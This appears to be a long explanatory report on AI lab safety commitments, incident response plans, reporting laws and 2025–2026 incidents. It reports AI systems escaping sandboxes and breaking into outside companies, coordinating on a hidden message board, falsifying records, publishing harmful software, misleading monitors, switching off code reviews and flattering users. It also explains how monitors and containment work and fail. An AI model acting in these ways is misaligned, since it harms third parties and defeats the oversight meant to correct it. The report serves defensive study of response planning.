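The commitments that depend on competitors are also an unlikely cause. Amodei described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which would make it difficult for Anthropic to claim a clear lead. The available evidence therefore suggests that the decision about the release was also a fresh judgement. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, but version 3.4 was still current, so the company had not written the higher standard for training into a new version.

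Anthropic similarly held back Claude Mythos Preview for four months, according to *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026), although the policy had not required it to. Both cases count against the view that only a binding promise could make the company delay a release. They also show the weakness of relying on judgement, because outsiders could not have predicted either decision from the policy and can't use it to tell when Anthropic should end the current pause.

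Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress on safety and security by January was unsatisfactory. A review date is useful, but he did not define satisfactory progress. A stronger plan would state in November how often testers may get past the classifiers and who will decide in January whether the results are good enough.

Meeting one of Anthropic's public goals did not settle that question. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6, almost three months early, the company met its goal of finding ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The goal measured how well Anthropic could find weaknesses, not how many there were. Better testing could even lead a company to discover that its safeguards are inadequate, though Anthropic has not given this as the cause of the pause.

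The 14-day wait comes closest to a proper plan because it has a trigger, an action and a time limit. Someone still has to decide whether a new model advances the frontier, but the rest leaves little room for dispute. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules the wait as far too short. A clear rule that is easy to follow can still do too little, and companies may find it easiest to be precise about the promises that burden them least.

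Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He also estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of its research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. These figures come from a model of future AI progress and are very uncertain, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor measure of how much it slows a company.

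The financial cost is also unclear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. By Mowshowitz's standard, the pause is evidence against his prediction, but he could reasonably wait to see how long it lasts.

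### Promising in advance

Karnofsky defends version 3.0, as Mowshowitz reports it, by arguing that companies don't know enough to choose binding commitments wisely and so will regret some of them. Anthropic's history supports him. Its early thresholds included an ability that it later judged less dangerous, and its later levels might have required security that no company could achieve. A company that kept such a promise could waste months on the wrong safeguard instead of building a better one.

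An if-then commitment gives the public little protection if the company can revise it as soon as it becomes expensive. A company can easily promise a pause when no model is close to the threshold, but the promise has to hold years later, when the model exists, competitors have similar ones, and people in the company have sincere reasons to think the rule was naive.

Both arguments are strongest for promises about the distant future, such as Anthropic's 2023 commitments about models several generations away. The planners of Operation Eagle Claw set their minimum number of helicopters for a single mission with a known aircraft and route, so their limit had little time to become outdated. A failure plan for one release is more like the helicopter limit, because it only has to last until the company replaces the model.

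For longer commitments, a company could limit in advance how it can change its rules. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, which still lets it relax a rule for a model that is almost ready. It could instead promise that stricter rules will apply immediately and looser ones only to models whose training starts after publication. People would then have to argue for a looser rule before they knew which release it would help.

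That arrangement would sometimes leave a company stuck with a bad rule for months. The company could allow a public waiver for one model, with written reasons and board approval, as NASA allowed waivers for a single shuttle flight. Mulloy's repeated waivers before Challenger show how such an exception can become routine. The company could reduce this risk by requiring outside approval for a second waiver of the same rule.

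Amodei would go further and give the power to a government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. But Johnson reports that he favours a law under which a federal agency could stop companies from training or deploying more capable models without matching safeguards. This would turn if-then commitments into legal requirements that apply to competitors as well, which addresses Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause. It would not make the tests any less ambiguous. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects disputed judgements about risk to be unavoidable. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, because officials could measure that more easily than danger. (Measuring it would still require access to the companies' records.)

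Another proposal is that companies make retroactive commitments. They would imagine what they would have promised several years ago, before they had today's products to protect, and then act as if they had promised it. Someone writing in 2020, for example, might have called for a pause as soon as a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done both, or come close. On this view, companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on suitable safeguards and those safeguards are in place.

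The proposal helps people notice how far standards have shifted. Behaviour that would have alarmed people in 2020 can seem normal once it has appeared in several models without a disaster, as O-ring damage came to seem normal at NASA. But nobody made these promises, so people can imagine ones that support their present view, such as a strict promise for a critic or a lenient one for a chief executive. The condition for ending the pause is also weak, because safety researchers may never agree.

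Anthropic could apply the idea without imagining anything, because version 1.0 of its policy is still public. In each risk report, it could state what that version would have required for its current models, which of those requirements it isn't meeting, and why it now thinks they were wrong.

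## Response plans for misaligned models

A company can meet every capability threshold in its safety framework and still find, weeks after a release, that the model is misbehaving. Its staff then need to know what to do in the next hour. *Deployment Corrections*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, was an early attempt to work this out in detail. The paper borrows its outline from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for break-ins, watch for them, contain them and repair the damage. It covers only models that customers reach through servers the developer controls.

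### Noticing the problem

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how large developers monitor their models in layers. Fast filters screen requests and answers as they happen, slower programs recheck whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns that both missed. But in a study the paper cites of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A response plan therefore needs a way for customer complaints to reach the engineer on duty, including on weekends.

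A hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections* shows how much the choice of signal matters. One copy of a model, assigned to develop an antiviral drug, intercepts customers' requests to other copies and replaces them with its own to get more computing power. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of answers are unrelated to the customer's request, and the share rises to about 30% over the next hour. Once customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, a limit the company set in advance, access automatically closes for all but essential users.

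People see only about one in ten bad answers, because software handles the rest. Even if customers marked every bad answer they saw, the recorded rate would be about 1.5% in the first hour. It would reach the 3% limit only when 30% of all answers were wrong, so the problem could double before the limit triggered a response. A company could find such a gap between recorded and actual rates in advance by feeding its monitor a known share of bad answers and seeing when the alarm sounds.

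Whoever receives an alarm has to decide whether it signals a real incident, a harmless event such as an authorised security test, or a mistake by the monitor. With an agent, the hardest question is often whether the user asked for what it did, because deleting a database is a disaster unless the user requested it. The monitoring software should therefore show the user's instructions next to the alarm.

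If most alarms are false, staff start to ignore them. *Deployment Corrections* suggests a low threshold for mild responses and a high threshold for drastic ones, which works only if the company has some mild responses ready.

### Restricting a model by degrees

The framework sorts possible responses into five groups. The table applies them to a coding agent that has begun changing files outside its assignment.

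| Kind of restriction | Example | Weakness when the model itself is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Keep access only for a list of approved customers | Approved customers still get the faulty model |
| Frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | The agent does the same harm more slowly |
| Capabilities | Stop the agent from setting itself new tasks | Staff may not know which ability causes the problem |
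| Uses | Cut it off from live systems, the web or other tools | Customers may have built products around those tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power or, at the extreme, delete it | Everything that depends on the model stops |

Limiting who can use a model, or how often, works best against people who misuse it. In the antiviral case, the essential customers who kept their access still got irrelevant answers to about 15% of their requests. When the model is at fault, taking away its tools is often a better first step, since customers can still use it to answer questions or suggest code.

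*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, gives more concrete steps for containing a single agent: cancel its credentials, block its outgoing connections, freeze its queue of pending tasks and save a copy of its workspace. An engineer in a hurry might stop after cancelling the credentials, but the agent could still run any pending tasks that don't need them.

Companies have withdrawn models quickly before. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours for its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which was built for scientists but made things up, after three days. Few businesses could have come to depend on either in that time. *Deployment Corrections* warns that companies may hesitate longer to withdraw a model that many other products rely on. Restrictions short of withdrawal matter more for such a model, because staff will probably use them sooner than they would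 withdraw it.

### Who may act

*Deployment Corrections* recommends that companies decide how much to automate, how many people may act, and how binding the plan should be, but it doesn't recommend one division of authority.

Automatic responses are suited to stopping harm that would be done before a person could react, such as a model copying its weights out of the company. They are less suited to ambiguous behaviour, because a program can't easily ask the customer what they wanted.

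Giving more people the authority to act helps when the usual decision-maker is unreachable. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the line can pull a cord to pause production, and Amazon lets its customer-support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. In the antiviral case, the security chief and the chief executive are asleep at 5 a.m., so the night team's leader checks the playbook and shuts the model down.

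Contracts can undermine this authority. If a company has promised customers that a model will almost always be available, it may have to pay refunds for every shutdown, and the engineer on duty may know this. *Deployment Corrections* recommends writing exceptions for emergencies into these contracts and calculating the cost of refunds before deployment.

### Evidence, messages and substitutes

Switching off the machine an agent runs on may be the quickest way to stop it, but doing so can also erase the best record of what the agent was doing. It is safer to cut the network connection first, copy the agent's memory and then switch off the machine. *SoK* lists what to keep: logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, the conversation, the documents the agent retrieved and snapshots of its memory.

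Sidhu and colleagues also propose keeping records of the company's own decisions, such as changes to the agent's permissions and the approvals behind them. Without these, investigators might learn that the agent could reach a live database but not why someone gave it access. Some of the logs will contain customers' private data, so the company should decide in advance who may read them.

*Deployment Corrections* recommends that the company first contact customers whose safety depends on the model, such as a mental-health service, and explain what they can use instead. An email and a public notice may be enough for individual subscribers. The company should also alert the relevant government agencies and any developers whose models might have the same fault.

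The substitute could be an older model, ordinary software or a person. An older model is convenient, but it may share the fault, particularly if the company trained both in similar ways. The company in the antiviral case keeps its earlier models offline until it knows whether they could behave in the same way. A hospital that had counted on one of them would have no substitute during that time. For such customers, the plan needs a substitute that doesn't use the same family of models.

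### Turning the model back on

*Deployment Corrections* sets an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can fail catastrophically, and would involve outside testers. It points to the Covid-19 vaccine trials as an example of shared authority, in which the company did not decide alone whether it was safe to continue, though the process could be slow. When a participant fell ill, the investigator had to tell the sponsoring company, which told the regulator and an independent safety board. If the board or the company found the case worrying, the trial paused while the board investigated and recommended what to do. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

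A misaligned model should have to do more than pass the test it failed before the company restores its tools. Retraining may have removed the behaviour, or it may have taught the model to avoid it only when someone seems to be testing, a possibility that already concerns METR's reviewers. A better condition would be for staff to explain what caused the behaviour and show that the model behaves well in situations the retraining did not cover. The company could then restore the tools one at a time.

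### When the developer can't contain the model alone

In 2025 several groups began to plan for models that their developers can no longer simply switch off. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) reviews their work. Somani and colleagues at RAND proposed a framework for emergency preparedness that emphasises readiness within organisations and coordination among them. Boudreaux and colleagues, also at RAND, argued that this planning was urgent and outlined the institutions it would need. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, has its own classification of incidents, and Gruetzemacher describes it as thorough and more specific.

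His own framework covers only catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He divides the extremely costly cases into accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, and adversarial cases, in which a system intentionally undermines human control. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. For adversarial cases he recommends increasingly severe steps. Officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

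| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major restrictions on infrastructure | Automatic off-switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it |
| Class 1: major restrictions | Regulators order emergency shutdowns, and officials split up national networks | Officials shut down networks, deny the system computing power and coordinate with other countries |
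| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Several countries shut systems down together | Officials cut power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A developer acting alone can carry out only the class 0 responses, which are the mildest and are limited to a single data centre. Anything larger needs governments, network operators and power companies, however good the developer's own plan is.

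Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it. An adversarial system might have hidden copies of itself on other people's devices, and these could restart if officials lifted the restrictions before removing them. The same order makes sense in a much smaller incident. Before a company restores an agent's access, staff should look for accounts the agent opened, tasks it scheduled and passwords it copied.

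Staff will often struggle to tell an accident from an adversary at the start, when they may see that a log has disappeared but not why. A company could avoid the question by using the circuit breaker in every case, then applying the stricter adversarial standard before resetting it. This would cause more downtime whenever the problem was an ordinary bug. Following Gruetzemacher's advice that circuit breakers should fail safe would also help, because an agent would then lose its connection if the breaker stopped working.

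The framework is based on scenarios and on analogies with power grids, financial markets and nuclear strategy, and nobody has tested it in a real loss of control. It also does not cover detection, which Gruetzemacher calls crucial but beyond the scope of his paper.

### What companies have written down

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, committed the company to developing "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" and running exercises to prepare for them. The scenarios included pausing training, responding to a security incident and restricting access to a model. The policy didn't include the procedures themselves, so an outsider couldn't tell from it who would act or how fast.

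Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's new law, also covers how the company responds to safety incidents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to separate documents of this kind. However, describing a response gives less assurance than promising to rehearse it.

Version 3.4 also describes Anthropic's plan to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. If the AI searching the logs were misaligned, it might miss or cover up another model's misbehaviour, so people would still need to check a sample of the logs themselves.

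Anthropic gave more detail in October 2024 about its plans for jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. When its monitoring or an outside tester found a new jailbreak, staff would patch the safeguards. If they couldn't patch them immediately, they would adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its limits, and send cases that needed judgement to human reviewers. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, but they contain a trigger, an action and a fallback, and a company could include the same three parts in a plan for an agent that exceeds its permissions.

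*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison across companies. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company had defined escalation procedures for incidents.

| Score for incident escalation | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | NVIDIA |
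| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | OpenAI, Amazon, Magic |
| 10% | Meta |
| 0% | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver, Cohere |

NVIDIA came first because it commits to regular drills of its emergency plans, although its framework scored only 16% overall. xAI described its responses in more detail than most but left every step to its own discretion. The companies have written more about approving a release than about what to do if the approval was a mistake. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, but only four did for incident escalation.

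Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had published. Google and Microsoft run some of the world's largest cloud services, so they almost certainly have engineers on call for outages. Their outage procedures may not help with a misaligned model, though, because a model can be fast, available and free of errors while doing something harmful. The scores also date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

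### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that count:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
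- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

California's definition of a reportable incident has four categories, and only deception is reportable before anyone is hurt. An agent that openly used a colleague's password and deleted a customer's records would probably fall outside all four, so a company that waited for a reportable incident would miss many useful warnings. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, now uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act covered only incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

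The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code's deadlines with the American ones.

| Rule | Event | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
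| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

A company can fulfil these reporting duties without being able to respond to an incident. If it discovered that a model had been deceiving its monitors, it could argue for ten days about whether to suspend the model, leave it running all that time, and still meet California's 15-day deadline. Reporting helps regulators and other developers learn from an incident but doesn't stop it. Anthropic has recommended a similar duty for developers to report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they occur.

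SB 53 comes closer to requiring a response, because it makes large developers publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. If a company's framework includes a 30-minute limit for suspending an agent, that limit may therefore become enforceable. But the possible fine also gives the company a reason to write something vaguer.

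China has described the response in more detail. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies are meant to prepare before an emergency, monitor continuously, act quickly and then review their response. The guidelines focus more on content and security than on catastrophic misalignment.

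Outside audits could show whether a company can respond to a misaligned model. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest scores for external audit to G42 and Anthropic, which both promised roughly yearly checks that they were following their own frameworks. Anthropic limited its checks to procedure rather than results. An auditor could go further by asking the company, at night and without warning, to restrict a test copy of a model, and then recording how long it took.

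### A worked example

This example is invented. A company is about to release a coding agent that can change customers' live software. Eight members of the team hold a premortem, and the leader tells them that the company withdrew the agent after six weeks. They settle on three likely causes:

- The agent kept failing a customer's code review, so it switched the review off, and faulty code reached live systems.
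- An alarm went off forty times a day, so the night engineer muted it.
- Sales had promised a launch date, so the team skipped its test of tasks that run for several days.

The team can recalibrate the alarm and run the missing test before the release. But the team can't rule out that the agent will switch off a review, so it writes a failure plan for that case.

| Part | What the team decides |
|---|---|
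| Trigger | A log shows that the agent has switched off a review, a test or a log without the user asking for it |
| Action | Stop the agent from changing live systems for every customer, but let it keep suggesting code for people to apply |
| Authority | The engineer on duty acts alone, and only the head of safety, who did not approve the release, can restore access |
| Time limit | Thirty minutes from the alarm to the restriction, and a review within twelve hours |
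| Evidence | Copy the logs and the agent's workspace before restarting anything |
| Message | "At (time) we stopped our coding agent from changing live systems. It had switched off a code review without permission. Please check every change it has made since (time). It can still suggest code. We will write again by (time)." |

The company then rehearses the plan with a test copy of the agent. The engineer applies the restriction in nine minutes, but agents that are already running keep their old permissions until they finish, which can take days. The team changes the software so that the restriction also applies to running agents. Participants in a tabletop exercise could easily have missed this problem, because they would all have assumed that the restriction worked.

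### Whether the plan pays

For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked ways to improve AI security. They put incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. The ranking is informed opinion rather than a measurement, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

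A company can make a rough estimate for a single plan. The plan is worth having if

p × h × t > k + f × s

where p is the chance of an incident during the period the plan covers, h is the harm per hour, and t is the number of hours by which the plan shortens the incident. On the other side, k is the cost of drafting and rehearsing the plan, f is the number of false alarms to expect in the same period, and s is the cost of each one.

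Suppose the company in the example estimates a 5% chance of an incident that would do $2 million of harm an hour, and expects the plan to prevent 20 hours of that harm. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $2 million × 20, or $2 million. Drafting and rehearsal cost $0.3 million. The company also expects an average of 0.5 false alarms at $1 million each, so the total expected cost is $0.8 million, which is less than the expected benefit. The table shows how the result changes when some of these numbers change.

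| Change | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0m | $0.8m | Gains $1.2m |
| Two false alarms instead of half a one | $2.0m | $2.3m | Loses $0.3m |
| Two false alarms, but a milder action makes each cost $0.25m | $2.0m | $0.8m | Gains $1.2m |
| A 1% chance of an incident instead of 5% | $0.4m | $0.8m | Loses $0.4m |

With the other numbers unchanged, the plan's benefit no longer exceeds its cost at 1.7 false alarms. The company can reduce false alarms by making the trigger stricter, but it will miss some real incidents. If a stricter trigger cut false alarms from 2 to 0.5 and missed two in five incidents, the benefit would fall to $1.2 million and the cost to $0.8 million. The benefit would again exceed the cost, but by less than if the company had made the action milder instead. This is a good argument for graded restrictions if the milder action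 stops the same harm.

The chance of an incident is the least reliable estimate, because a company releasing a new kind of agent has little experience to draw on. A manager who dislikes the plan can choose 1%, one who likes it can choose 5%, and nobody can prove either wrong. The company should at least write down its estimates before anyone calculates the result.

The formula also leaves out who bears the harm. A company that counted only its own losses might put the harm at $0.5 million an hour, because its customers would bear the rest, and would then reject a plan that is worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted. Repeated false alarms can also teach staff to respond slowly, which reduces the hours saved. But later releases can reuse much of the plan, so its cost per release should fall.

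The most serious omission is irreversible harm. Multiplying harm per hour by hours saved works only if stopping an incident sooner always reduces the harm. If an agent publishes a customer's medical records in its first minute, stopping it 20 hours sooner won't make them private again.

Rare disasters can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose the overall chance of an irreversible disaster costing $10 billion is one in 1,000 during the period the plan covers, and the plan would prevent one in ten such disasters. This adds $1 million to the expected benefit, enough to justify the plan even with two false alarms. If the chance is one in 10,000, it adds only $100,000 and the plan loses money again. Nobody can estimate such a small chance well enough to tell these cases apart, and it makes little sense to put a price on some losses, such as a large number of deaths.

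A company should therefore decide which irreversible harms it will not risk, then look for the least disruptive way to prevent them. In the example, it could withhold the agent's permission to switch off reviews. Customers would lose some convenience, and the company would still need the plan in case the agent found a way around the block.

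## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Real incidents are a harder test of foresight and planning than a hypothetical coding agent. To compare them, it helps to ask whether anyone had predicted the failure in writing, who noticed it and how soon, whether a response was ready, and what changed afterwards.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

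OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, had an entire section against it, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). Staff had also been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of its release process.

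Before the release, a few of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model said that this one felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The formal tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

These testers had already voiced their doubts, which is what a premortem is supposed to help people do, but no rule gave those doubts any weight against good test results. A premortem might still have made their unease more specific. A tester asked to imagine that the company had withdrawn the update, and to explain why, could well have written that it told people whatever they wanted to hear, and somebody could then have tested for that.

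OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Deployment Corrections* recommends this kind of graded response. OpenAI has not said whether it had written the steps down beforehand, but it did have an older version to restore.

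Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also added checks for sycophancy to its launch tests and planned early trials with volunteers.

OpenAI explained the failure twice in one week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback from users. OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts only in the second, where it also said that several changes to the model had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. A premortem on any one of those changes might therefore have found nothing.

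### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw, got online and looked for ways to cheat on the test.

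Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

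OpenAI had built the sandbox partly to block unauthorised outside connections, so it had foreseen that a model might try to get online. It described the agents' cooperation as unexpected, but according to its technical report, some of its staff had seen that cooperation weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of what this meant |
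| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI closed the known routes, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
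| July 19–20 | Another security alert led back to the test | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face found the intrusion first and had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder.

Restarting the tests did at least as much harm as the decision of June 27. OpenAI resumed them on July 7, and agents were back on the internet early the next day. Staff had treated the problem as a security fault and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about, but they had not worked out why the agents were looking for vulnerabilities. If OpenAI had required an explanation of the behaviour before restarting, it would probably have kept the tests paused for longer.

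OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it lacked clear rules on which model behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI began adding these rules after the incident. Hacking looks normal in a hacking test, which probably made it harder for the on-call staff to see that this test had gone wrong.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one new rule that is close to a failure plan. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They now need evidence that continuing is safe, as the weather officer did under NASA's 1988 launch criteria.

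The events of July 19 suggest how such a rule could help. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems. They read 956 stored secrets there, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A pause within half an hour of the alert would have come before they read the secrets. But staff didn't connect the alert to the hacking test until later, so at 12:33 they might not have known what to pause.

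OpenAI also had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company now requires this monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing. OpenAI also paused some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

### Anthropic's search of old records

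OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. It began searching on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases among 141,006 test runs. It notified the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

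In each case, a Claude model entered real companies' systems while trying to solve an invented exercise. An outside contractor, Irregular, had built the tests. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models could reach the internet even though Anthropic had told them they could not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) therefore called the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

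By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind and come to think that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

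Another model had stopped its attack by itself once it identified its target as real. In July, Anthropic counted this as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers reran the episode, the model usually kept attacking, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

The company also found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

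Anthropic had enough data to detect these cases months earlier but had not thought to look for them. The earliest of the first three dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, while the January case went unnoticed for about seven. The public library's automatic checks had removed the harmful software in less than an hour, but Anthropic did not know about that case until July. Once staff knew what to look for, they needed about a day to find it.

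Anthropic's search was like a premortem taken literally, because staff supposed that the failure had already happened and looked for it. After a premortem, a company could search its logs for signs that each failure on its list had already occurred, without waiting for a competitor's accident.

That method is limited because people search where they expect to find something. Anthropic's first search left out some tests that turned out to have internet access. A model can also leave misleading records. One of Anthropic's existing monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

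Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models, but it acknowledged that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. None of those tests had included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

Anthropic had also worried about security in general. In April it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, where the danger appeared, and especially those run by outside contractors.

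Anthropic had one more warning, though a faint one, when it compared two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first on exercises that taught appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task was impossible. It trained the second without them, and that version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse. As with GPT-4o, strong evidence that people liked the product outweighed a weak sign of trouble. To prevent this, a company would have to decide before testing how bad a result must be to count against release.

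On August 31, Anthropic announced several changes:

- A new monitor blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment or use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside testers must check before every test that the environment is isolated, and confirm that the task can be solved.
- Their instructions must tell the model which systems are off limits, because a statement that it has no internet access may be false.
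- Testers must watch each run as it happens and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until these rules were in place. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. The monitor has a clear trigger and an immediate action, but Anthropic did not say who may restart a test that the monitor has stopped.

### The AI Security Institute, Meta and Google

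The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident from July 25 to 28. Its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of agents acting without permission on the live internet during 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. These actions targeted real people and organisations, but they failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

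Out-Law reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* says the incident took about an hour to contain. Staff ended the tests, quarantined the systems involved, and later that day cut off everyone's access to the models.

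Detection took at most three days, the fastest among the break-ins whose dates are known. The signal helped, because staff can see data leaving a system without first deciding what a model intended. Still, the activity began four days after OpenAI's public warning. AISI may have thought the warning did not apply, since OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment and AISI's environment was open by design.

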